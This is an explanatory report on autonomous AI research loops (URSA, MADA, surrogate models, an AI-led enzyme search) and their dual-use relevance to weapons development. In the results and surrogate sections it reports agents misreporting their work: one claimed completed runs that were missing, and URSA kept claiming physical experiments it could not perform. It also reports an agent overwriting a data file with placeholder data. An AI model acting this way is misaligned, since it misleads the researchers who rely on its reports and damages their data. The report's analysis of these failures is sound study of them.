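# Autonomous AI research loops and their use in weapons development

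## What an autonomous research loop is

An autonomous research loop is a cycle of reading, proposing, testing and revising that an AI system runs mostly by itself. The tests are usually computer simulations. The system proposes a design, a physics program computes how that design would behave, and the system uses the result to make its next proposal. Engineers have long worked this way by hand. Since about 2023, language models, the technology behind chatbots, have taken over more of the steps, and several US national laboratories have built such loops for fusion and materials research.

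### One turn of the loop

Suppose an engineer at a ventilation equipment company asks the system, in plain English, to make a fan quieter without reducing its airflow. The system searches for papers on fan noise and finds that much of the sound arises where air leaves the back edge of the blade, and that a serrated edge can reduce it. It then proposes twenty blade shapes that differ in twist, sweep, width and depth of serration. A physics program computes the airflow and noise of each. The system ranks the results, finds that deep serrations helped only on swept blades, and proposes twenty more shapes similar to the best one. The cycle repeats until the designs stop improving, the computing budget runs out or the engineer stops it.

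The component that reads and plans is an *agent*, a language model that acts through software tools with limited human direction. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request to run a program such as a search, a simulation or the scheduler that queues jobs on a supercomputer. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose its next step.

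The physics program is a *simulator*, which computes how a physical system behaves from the equations that govern it, in this case the equations of moving air. Good simulators are slow, so many loops add a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model trained on past simulator results to predict the simulator's result for a new design. The surrogate can screen thousands of blades in the time the simulator takes for one, but it is less accurate.

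Two choices fix what the loop can find. The *design space* is the set of all designs it may consider, given by the variables (twist, sweep, width, serration depth) and their permitted ranges. If the engineer caps serrations at five millimetres, the loop will never propose six. The *objective* is the number the loop tries to raise or lower, and it encodes what the designer wants. For the fan it might be:

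score = noise in decibels + λ × (shortfall in airflow below the required minimum)

The loop searches for a design with a low score. The constant λ sets how many extra decibels of noise the engineer would accept to recover one unit of lost airflow. If λ is zero, the best-scoring fan barely moves any air. A subtler mistake is to measure noise at only one speed, which can produce a blade that is quiet at that speed and loud at every other.

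### Two running examples

This report uses two systems from US nuclear weapons laboratories as examples throughout. Both have worked on inertial confinement fusion, in which rapidly compressing a small fuel capsule produces fusion. Researchers study it for energy and for nuclear stockpile research.

*URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) presents the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, an open-source set of agents from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The agents plan, search the web and the literature, debate hypotheses and run simulators. In a first fusion study, they found strong designs in fewer simulator runs than a standard search method.

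The Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use, on simulated fuel capsules. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and specialist agents set up the simulations, run them on a supercomputer and choose the next designs. In one later case, they carried out a campaign of about 1,800 runs.

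Neither system is limited to fusion. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) lists materials, manufacturing and stockpile modernization (the renewal of US nuclear weapons) among the areas where the software could help. Policy writers use the term *dual use* for knowledge or tools that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

*Uplift* is the usual word for how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources they have. The uplift from a research loop therefore depends on what those other resources are. A fan company with its own simulator and an acoustics engineer may only save time. Someone with neither might reach a design that was previously beyond them, or might gain nothing because they cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

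### What a loop is not

A chatbot can also suggest a quieter blade, drawing on its training text and whatever it can look up, but nothing in the exchange tests whether the blade works. Grosskopf and colleagues doubt that a language model could reason its way to a good fusion design without tools to check it. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory demonstrated MADA at a supercomputing conference in 2025, the lab's engineer Charles Jekel said that the models have only a naive grasp of complex physics, but that it improves greatly once they can run validated simulations.

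A script that sweeps parameters has the opposite limitation, because it runs the simulator but doesn't use the results to choose later runs. Four variables with ten values each make 10,000 runs, and the script will work through all of them even if the first hundred show that half the space is hopeless. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MADA with the workflow managers that laboratories already use, which run jobs and move data automatically but need a scientist to specify every step and the search strategy beforehand. This contrast can be overstated, since conventional optimization programs have for decades used earlier results to choose the next test. The agent also does the work around that search: reading, turning a goal in English into an objective, setting up the runs, repairing failed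 ones and changing the plan.

Robotic laboratories run physical experiments. Many only carry out a person's instructions, as *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* notes of remote "cloud" laboratories. A laboratory where software also picks the next experiment from the last result is usually called a self-driving laboratory. A research loop doesn't need robots, but it can use them. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a wider project around URSA, and the laboratory's *ArtIMis* page describes a version in which models propose alloys, robots make small samples, and the measured strength goes back into the models.

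### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a wide range. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sort agents by the role left to that user. Applied to the fan, their five roles look like this:

| The engineer's role | How the study runs |
|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer plans everything and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarizing a paper |
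| Collaborator | Engineer and agent share the work, and the engineer can edit or take over any part |
| Consultant | The agent plans and runs the study, and asks for advice and preferences along the way |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step |
| Observer | The engineer sees a log and the finished blade, and can do nothing except switch the agent off |

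An *approval checkpoint* is a point where the loop must wait for a person to agree before continuing. MADA had one before each new batch of studies in its 1,800-run campaign. The Livermore team had earlier tried fully autonomous agents and found that they wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend "bounded autonomy", in which agents do the routine work and experts make the expensive decisions.

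Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can let a weak agent run unattended or require a very capable one to ask permission at every step. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes judging autonomy by the outermost feedback loop that a system can reliably close without a mandatory human step, rather than by the number of agents. By that test, a large team of agents that needs human approval at each stage is less autonomous than a single program that finishes a narrow experiment alone. For misuse, the distinction between a user who approves an agent's actions and one who only observes them may matter little, because an approval step catches the agent's mistakes but does not stop a user who wants the harmful result. Feng and colleagues observe that if a user can unlock a risky task with one simple approval, the risk is about the same as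 if the agent had needed none.

A second scale, from King (2026), *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, measures how much of the science the machine does. It runs from level 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to level 5, where a system picks important problems and invents new methods without human intervention. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, but people fix the question and the set of options in advance. The fan loop is at level 3 if simulations count as experiments. King finds no existing system with the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

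### From Adam to the national laboratories

Programs that reason about scientific data date back to the 1960s, when a Stanford team built DENDRAL to infer molecular structures from laboratory measurements. Adam, a "robot scientist" that King and his colleagues commissioned at the end of 2005, was the first machine to run the whole research cycle physically. Biologists knew that yeast cells contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with gene databases to guess which genes were responsible. It then grew yeast to test the guesses, read the results and revised its hypotheses. Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*, and people stepped in only to maintain the equipment and restock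 supplies. A successor, Eve, applied the approach to early drug discovery, and King regards it as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

Adam's builders had to write out its knowledge in formal logic, for one narrow field. Language models removed much of that labour. Chemistry agents that used them appeared in 2023, including Coscientist, which combined language models with web search, code and laboratory automation, and ChemCrow, which gave a model specialist chemistry tools. In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, which was designed to produce a researcher's entire output. It generated ideas in machine learning, checked them for novelty, ran numerical experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it. A second version in 2025 explored branching lines of experiment and used a model that can read images to improve the figures. King judges that the first version automated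 the production of papers more than it produced insight, because its findings stayed close to the code it started from.

URSA and MADA, both from 2025, brought the method to heavy physics simulation. Grosskopf and colleagues started from the AI Scientist and replaced its fixed sequence of stages with agents that can loop back and revise. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex materials simulation from start to finish. The Genesis Mission, which the US Energy Department has led since November 2025, brought federal money and organization. It had 300 projects under way by the autumn of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Members of the public can now install MADA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *MADA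 Setup Reference Card* (2026) points users to public code and to a gateway where they can request access to a commercial language model.

### Where loops stand in late 2026

Progress has been fastest where checking an answer takes almost no time or money. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Simulated design falls between the two. Its runs take minutes to days, and the results are only as good as the physics in the simulator.

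Open-ended research is much harder for these systems. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted the 15 resulting problems, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its own code or reported numbers that contradicted the records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best by a wide margin. Of its 15 papers, 11 passed the integrity check, but only one of those was also complete.

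The zero is partly due to strict marking, since a paper fails if it misses a single item. When Lee and colleagues lowered the bar to 90 percent of items, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers met the scientists' conditions for success. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead warrants some caution. The failures in the working logs are harder to attribute to marking. One agent planned a set of experiments, scheduled only some of them, and then based its completeness check on the schedule instead of the plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were finished, even though four planned runs were missing.

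A smaller test had a similar result. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and six days to answer them. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account, attributes the failures to poor judgement about which directions to pursue and a failure to abandon dead ends. The same agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and two papers are a small sample.

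A third study seems to show the opposite. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, on themes that people had chosen. These studies scored higher than human preprints for rigour, but only 20 percent introduced a new concept, method or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. The rigour score deserves less weight than it first appears, because the same study found that running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they had only the text. Lee and colleagues checked papers against code and logs.

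*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concluded in July that no agent had yet made a novel discovery and confirmed it experimentally from end to end. In the best recent cases, people chose the problem and carried out the physical experiments. Adam did confirm new findings about yeast with its own robots, but its builders had settled the question, the equipment and the form of every possible hypothesis before it began. The newer systems have much greater range, but they have yet to combine it with Adam's ability to test its own ideas in the physical world.

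## Searching the literature and proposing ideas

A research loop with no results of its own yet has to take its first proposal from published work. In the fan example, the agent tried serrated blades because it had found papers about noise at the back edge of a blade. Readers can see in detail how this works in the Los Alamos system URSA, because Grosskopf and colleagues published its agents' control code and prompts (the written instructions each model receives).

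### From a question to a summary

The agent starts by turning the question into search queries. A database of papers won't match "make this fan quieter without reducing its airflow" very well, so it writes something narrower, such as "trailing edge serration fan noise". The wording limits the results, so that query will find papers on serrations but probably none on motor mountings.

URSA's literature agent searches arXiv, a free online repository of research papers. It keeps the results in arXiv's default order and downloads the top ones, up to a number set by the user. A program then extracts the text of each paper. Plain text leaves out the charts, so the agent has a vision model write a short description of each image and adds these descriptions to the end of the text. This can matter a good deal for engineering work, since the curve of noise against serration depth may appear only in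 a figure.

A language model next summarizes each paper separately, with the user's question in the prompt, so someone who wanted a cheaper fan would get a different summary of the same paper. The model is told to list findings from the text and from the figures in separate sections and to note any contradictions between them. Finally, the agent merges the summaries into one overview.

Grosskopf and colleagues demonstrated the agent on three papers about the radius of neutron stars, the dense remnants of collapsed stars. The first summary gives roughly 12.5 kilometres, the second about 12.4 for a typical star and the third 11 to 12. The error ranges overlap, but the merged output only lists the summaries one after another, so the reader has to work out whether the lower estimate is a real disagreement. The agent reported that figures and text agreed in all three papers, so the example doesn't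 show whether it would catch a contradiction between them. The team reports no accuracy score for the demonstration.

Mistakes can enter at every step. A model that writes references from memory can invent papers. URSA's literature agent is less likely to do this because it downloads actual papers along with their author lists, but its summaries can still credit a real paper with a claim it never made. Missed contrary evidence is harder to notice. A paper in which serrations made a fan louder might rank eleventh when the agent downloads ten. Or the summary might omit the one sentence saying that the benefit disappeared at high speed, and later agents that work only from the summary would miss it. A separate URSA agent that researches the open web is instructed to report conflicting information, and a reviewing prompt checks its answers for unsupported claims, but both are limited to what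 the search retrieved.

### Planning and debate

URSA's planning agent uses three kinds of model call to turn a goal into steps. The first kind drafts the plan. For the fan, the plan might be to collect noise measurements from papers, build a starting blade shape, simulate it and compare it with the existing product. Each step must include a description, its expected outputs, a test of success and whether it requires code.

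A reviewing call then checks the draft for clarity, completeness, relevance, feasibility and efficiency. It either returns changes to make or includes a fixed approval word that the control program checks for. The last call converts the plan into a list with the same named fields for every step, so ordinary software can read it and pass the steps to other agents one at a time. If the format is wrong, the software returns an error message and the model tries again.

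No person takes part in this approval, so it is not an approval checkpoint. It also isn't binding, because the user sets a maximum number of review rounds, and when those run out the plan goes forward even if the reviewer hasn't approved it.

The review can also fail to catch an infeasible plan, even with an instruction to check feasibility. When Grosskopf and colleagues asked URSA to find metal alloys suited to low temperatures, the plan included making samples and testing them in a laboratory, which URSA could not do. The researchers told it so several times, in increasingly blunt terms, but it kept planning physical experiments, and the execution agent kept claiming to have completed them.

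For questions without an obvious answer, URSA has a second method, a debate between three roles. A *generator* proposes a solution, a *critic* looks for flaws, and a *competitor* explains how a rival would beat the proposal. In the fan example, the generator might suggest deep serrations. The critic objects that they will collect dust, and the competitor argues that a larger, slower fan would be quieter with no serrations at all. The generator must then revise its idea and state what it changed. The debate runs for a preset number of rounds, whether or not the roles agree, and a final model call then writes a solution from the whole exchange.

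All three roles can search the web, but they work from short summaries of the results and do not open the pages. In the fusion study, the researchers also put the full text of a published paper on capsule design into the prompt, so they had already made the most important choice about what to read.

Google's AI co-scientist handles competing ideas differently. King describes it as a set of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. URSA's debate revises a single line of thought, so a poor first idea may end up as a poor idea with better arguments. The co-scientist keeps many hypotheses and compares them in pairs, and each gains or loses rating points as a chess player would. Under the usual chess formula, hypothesis A should beat hypothesis B with probability

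P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 percent of comparisons. But a language model judges these contests, so a high rating mainly shows that the model finds a hypothesis persuasive.

It is unclear how much the debating adds. Grosskopf and colleagues leave open whether gains like theirs come from the arrangement of agents or from better underlying models. If one model plays every role, the critic may share the generator's blind spots. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists "cognitive monoculture" among the current limitations of AI scientists.

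### Combining scattered facts

A new hypothesis can be built entirely from published facts. King gives the example of Don Swanson, an information scientist who noticed in 1986 that one body of research connected fish oil with blood viscosity and another connected blood viscosity with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. No paper had connected fish oil with Raynaud's. Swanson combined the findings and hypothesized that fish oil might treat the condition.

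Such gaps persist because nobody can read everything, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of findings. A set of n findings contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 findings contain 499,500. Most of those pairs are meaningless, and an agent that can read across fields and discard them quickly has an advantage over a specialist who knows only one of the two literatures.

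Compiling papers also helps with practical work. One paper may describe a blade shape, another the simulator settings that reproduce its noise, and a third the manufacturing fault that ruined an earlier version. Together they make a usable plan that no single paper contains. US secrecy rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a sensitive relationship that no single fact reveals. Such a collection might still not help a malicious group, which would need much more than information.

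Two correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. For example, fish oil might thin the blood only slightly, while Raynaud's patients might need a large change. It would then be wrong to conclude from the two papers that fish oil helps these patients.

### The enzyme search

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its model Claude had searched DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are already widely used in biotechnology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

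Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that conventional search programs sort genetic data by features someone chose beforehand, so they miss oddities that nobody thought to list. A human expert might notice one, but cannot read billions of records. The team wanted to see if language models could notice such oddities at scale.

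In 21 hours, about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20, according to Goel (2026) in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* gives the fullest account of the discovery. The agents had instructions to look for uncharacterized genes beside the enzyme, with no mention of repeated DNA. One supervising agent sent another to inspect a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of the four letters that stand for its building blocks, and noted that a short motif repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps,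 compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and filed a report for people to review. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and an additional protein. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 journal article that had described both an enzyme of this type and the non-coding region next to it. On that account, the new step was recognizing that the region contained repeats and that the three parts belonged together.

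Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, raised a stronger challenge. He said that his group's unpublished work described the same genes in the same viruses. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told the Anadolu news agency, in an interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), that the model had access to parts of his research files and messages.

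Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he cannot prove that his material reached the model. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told Anadolu that the task was narrow and that experts had already prepared the data. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, because they received a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

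These views conflict less than the headlines suggest. People chose the enzyme family, told the agents to examine neighbouring genes and ran the laboratory tests, but the agent seems to have noticed the repeats without a hint. Yoon and colleagues base the claim about the repeats on the session transcripts, which are better evidence than the company's announcement but come from the same company. Neither the transcripts nor a literature search can settle whether the finding was new. An agent that checks only published papers will miss a result in an unfinished dissertation and may present a rediscovery as new.

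### Why a good idea still needs a test

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026, revised in late October), still describes the system's function as unknown. Human-led laboratory work showed that cells produce a set of short RNA molecules from the repeats, but it did not show that the enzyme is active or that it edits genes.

Anthropic's next search, for relatives of the main vault protein, involved more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures found in animal cells, and their purpose has been a mystery since 1986. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude helped search 15 billion proteins and found relatives in bacteria and in viruses that infect them. Researchers put candidate genes into laboratory bacteria. Fifteen yielded protein that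 the team could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, found the database result unsurprising because earlier work had hinted at it, but he saw the experimental proof that the particles form as the advance.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this imbalance to grow as the cost of producing a hypothesis falls towards zero while the cost of physical testing stays roughly the same. The backlog then moves to the laboratory. More reading does not remove it, because past data can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other, and they provide little information about conditions nobody has tried. For example, a paper on serrated blades reports results for a particular blade at particular speeds, but the engineer's fan has a different hub, motor and casing.

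Simulation can answer some of these questions with fewer resources, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend it as a filter before physical experiments. URSA's fusion study shows why an agent needs this filter even when it has relevant literature. The agent had a published design paper in its prompt and had completed a full debate, but the first capsule it tested produced no fusion yield in the simulator. Its designs improved quickly once it had simulation results to work from.

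## Learned stand-ins for slow simulations

A research loop learns from each design it tests, but the tests are often slow. Detailed fusion simulations can take hours or days on some of the largest supercomputers, according to Grosskopf and colleagues. Even at one hour each, testing 100,000 fan blades one after another would take more than eleven years. A surrogate model cuts that time because it learns from a limited number of simulator runs.

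### How to build a surrogate

The developer first samples the design space, often with Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 20 blades, this method divides each variable's range into 20 equal slices and picks the blades so that every slice contains exactly one. The 20 runs therefore try 20 different values of each variable, such as serration depth or twist. A regular grid of 16 blades over four variables would try only two values of each.

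The simulator then computes the result for every sampled design. The runs are independent, so a supercomputer can do many at once. Next, software adjusts the model until its predictions match the results as closely as possible. Finally, the developer tests the model on runs that weren't used to fit it.

Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, followed these steps to reduce the air drag of cars. They simulated 450 shapes from three families of vehicle, trained the model on 360, used 45 to choose the best version of it and kept 45 for the final test. Its predictions of drag were off by 1.16 percent on average. Given two cars, it picked the one with less drag 94 percent of the time. This second figure may matter more for a search, since a surrogate that overestimates every blade's noise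 by three decibels will still pick the quietest one.

Another common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the simulator's result for held-out design i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction and ȳ is the average result. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that does no better than predicting the average every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. All these scores share a weakness. The held-out designs usually come from the same sample as the training designs, so a good score is no evidence that the surrogate works on designs of a different kind.

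### Gaussian processes

With a few hundred runs, a common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose the simulator has produced results for n designs. For a new design x, the prediction is a bell curve with

mean: m(x) = vᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: s²(x) = k(x, x) − vᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ v

The symbols have these meanings:

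- y is the column of n simulator results, measured from their average.
- k(x, x′) is the *kernel*, a formula for how closely the results of two designs should agree. A common one is a² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the designs, ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar, and a is the typical size of the variation in results.
- K is the n × n table of kernel values for every pair of simulated designs, and v is the column of kernel values between the new design and each simulated one.
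- σ² is the variance of any random noise in the results. It is zero, or close to it, for a simulator that gives the same answer every time.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The raised T turns a column into a row, and the raised −1 means the inverse of a matrix.

Suppose there is only one simulated blade, with no random error in the simulation result. Its serrations are 3 millimetres deep, and it is 2 decibels quieter than average. Suppose also that noise levels typically vary by 3 decibels (a = 3) and stay similar over about 1 millimetre of serration depth (ℓ = 1). For a depth of 3.5 millimetres, the formulas predict 1.8 decibels below average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. For 5 millimetres, they predict 0.3 decibels below average, with a standard deviation of almost 3, which is hardly better than having no data.

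The variance formula does not contain y, so once software has chosen a and ℓ, the uncertainty depends only on where the runs were, not on their results. If the airflow changes abruptly at some depth, a smooth kernel can give a wrong prediction with a narrow error range. Gaussian processes also become slow with large datasets, because doubling the number of runs makes the standard matrix calculation take about eight times as long.

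### URSA's surrogate-fitting test

Grosskopf and colleagues tested whether URSA could do this kind of work by itself. They gave it 484 runs of Helios, a fusion simulator, and asked it to build two surrogates that predict the logarithm of the neutron yield from five measurements of the fuel capsule's geometry. One was a Gaussian process and the other a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as its uncertainty.

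One planning agent divided the job into seven phases, and others broke each phase into smaller steps, which an execution agent carried out by writing and running code. As a test, the prompt gave only an approximate name for the key data column, and the system handled it. URSA compared the two models by R² and by *coverage*, the share of held-out results that fall inside the predicted range, which should be about 95 percent for a 95 percent range. Grosskopf and colleagues report that both models predicted well.

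URSA's agents competently automated routine statistical work, which is useful, but they did not have to decide what to model. People had already chosen the variables, run the simulations, and specified the types of model and the tests.

In one attempt, the execution agent's code failed while handling the data file, and the agent overwrote the file with placeholder data in the correct format instead of fixing the code. The researchers had a backup. This kind of error is especially dangerous for a surrogate because the held-out runs used to test it come from the same file. If the placeholder data follow a smooth pattern, the surrogate can pass its test even though its predictions have no connection to the physics. The researchers recommend isolating such agents from important data and giving them as few permissions as possible.

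### Predicting whole fields

Each of URSA's surrogates predicts one number, whereas a simulator computes quantities such as density, pressure and velocity at every point and moment. *Machine Learning Visualization Tool for Exploring Parameterized Hydrodynamics* (Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks trained to predict these fields as images. The network takes the design variables and a time as input. Its first layer produces a grid of 4 × 4 points, and each later layer doubles the resolution, up to 1,024 × 1,024 points in the largest models. A typical network has nearly 80 million adjustable numbers.

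A designer who has the whole predicted field can change the objective without running new simulations. An engineer who began with fan noise could later compute the force on the blade from the same predicted airflow. This is useful in fusion because designers usually have to weigh several plausible objectives, as Shachar and colleagues point out. In their version of MADA, the agents also train a whole-field surrogate and study its predicted images to decide which capsules to try next.

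These networks tend to blur fine detail. When Jekel and colleagues modelled a heavy gas mixing into a lighter one, the network reproduced the overall boundary but replaced the small swirls with a smooth, average density. The calculated value of an objective that depends on those swirls could be wrong even when the picture looks convincing.

A *neural operator* can take a wider range of inputs because it learns a mapping from one function to another, such as from the entire surface of a blade to the pressure over that surface. It can therefore handle shapes that a short list of variables can't describe, and many neural operators can give their output at any resolution. The car model by Fan and colleagues is a neural operator. But *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) notes that developers typically train a neural operator for one physical system, and that it performs poorly on new equations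 or boundary conditions unless they retrain or adapt it.

Researchers have recently tried to overcome this by training one large model on many kinds of physics and then adapting it with a smaller set of runs. McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, *Walrus*, on 19 scenarios, including plasma, sound waves and ordinary fluids, and released it publicly. It predicted better than earlier models of its kind over both short and long periods. *Kastor* (2026) builds on Walrus with a more efficient way to adapt such models, and reports a 42.9 percent average reduction in forecasting error.

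Adaptation still needs good data. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) warns that when data for the new problem are sparse or noisy, an adapted model may predict outcomes that are statistically likely but physically impossible. It is also unclear how far the broad training carries over. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) finds that researchers have done little testing on unfamiliar physics, and that the large public training datasets only partly cover shocks and fracture.

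### Combining cheap and costly simulations

Most simulators can run at several levels of detail. Fan and colleagues checked one car on a coarse mesh of 10 million points and a fine one of 171 million, and the two drag figures differed by only 2 percent. A *multi-fidelity* surrogate uses many cheap runs to learn the general pattern and a few costly ones to correct it. A standard form is

f_costly(x) ≈ ρ f_cheap(x) + δ(x)

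where f_cheap(x) and f_costly(x) are the results of the two simulations for design x, ρ is a scaling factor and δ(x) is a small surrogate for the remaining difference. The difference often varies more smoothly than the result itself, so a few costly runs may be enough to learn it. The method helps little if the cheap version leaves out the physics that matters. A mesh too coarse to represent the serrations cannot show which serrations are quietest.

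Humbird's *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science* describes IceCap, a Livermore project that uses learned stand-ins for slow simulations. IceCap combines several kinds of fusion simulation with models of how past experiments varied, and searches for designs that perform well repeatedly.

Fan and colleagues used a medium mesh, which gave results within 0.29 percent of the fine mesh's. The surrogate's answers differed from the simulator's by an average of 1.16 percent, and switching to the coarse mesh would have changed the simulator's answers by more than that.

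### What a surrogate costs

Menon and colleagues report that, in a study of colliding materials, MADA used a surrogate trained on 1,024 simulations that each took about 30 minutes to run. They say the surrogate makes a prediction in about 10 milliseconds, with a mean error below 5 percent on held-out designs.

| | Simulator alone | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 512 simulation-hours |
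| One design | 30 minutes | 10 milliseconds |
| 100,000 designs | 50,000 hours | 17 minutes |

Even counting the training runs, the surrogate saves about 99 percent of the simulation time for 100,000 designs. But it saves time only after about 1,000 queries, so it makes sense when many searches share it or one search needs many evaluations. For a small study, training it would take more simulation time than it saved. MADA needed fewer than 40 evaluations to find the best design in one of its searches, and 40 full simulations would have taken 20 simulation-hours.

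The 512-hour figure may also be too low. Menon and colleagues cite Jekel and colleagues as the source of the surrogate, but the earlier paper lists 2,985 simulations for the matching dataset, which would take almost 1,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Fitting the network takes additional computing time. Jekel and colleagues used 160 graphics processors for this model in 12-hour sessions, so one full session comes to 1,920 processor-hours. Shachar and colleagues needed far less for their fusion surrogate, which trained on about 3,000 simulations in an hour on four newer processors. Even with the higher figures, the surrogate saves a large amount of computing time compared with running 100,000 full simulations.

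The finished network by Jekel and colleagues is easy to move because it takes up only about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 2,100 for its training data. A laptop can use it to make a prediction in 0.2 seconds, so someone with a copy could explore that design space without a supercomputer or the original simulator. This could weaken attempts to control access to either. The developers list easier sharing as one of the network's benefits.

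Surrogates tend to save more time as the number of variables grows. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt et al., 2025) compared searches with and without a surrogate. The objective was to minimize the smallest distortion of space that a detector could register.

| Variables | Best result after five days, simulator alone | Best result with surrogate | Total time with surrogate |
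|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 9 hours |
| 85 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 16 hours |
| 169 | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 26 hours |

For the smallest detector, the simulator alone found a design almost five times better than the surrogate's, although it took much longer. For the largest, the surrogate's best design was about 200 times better than the simulator's. Much of this advantage comes from how each method works out which way to adjust 169 variables. The simulator has to test a small change in each one, which takes more than three minutes for one step of one design. The surrogate, a neural network, computes all the slopes directly and moves 20,000 designs by one step in under 0.3 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors the surrogate, which had graphics processors as well as the ordinary processors that the simulator used.

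### Where surrogates fail

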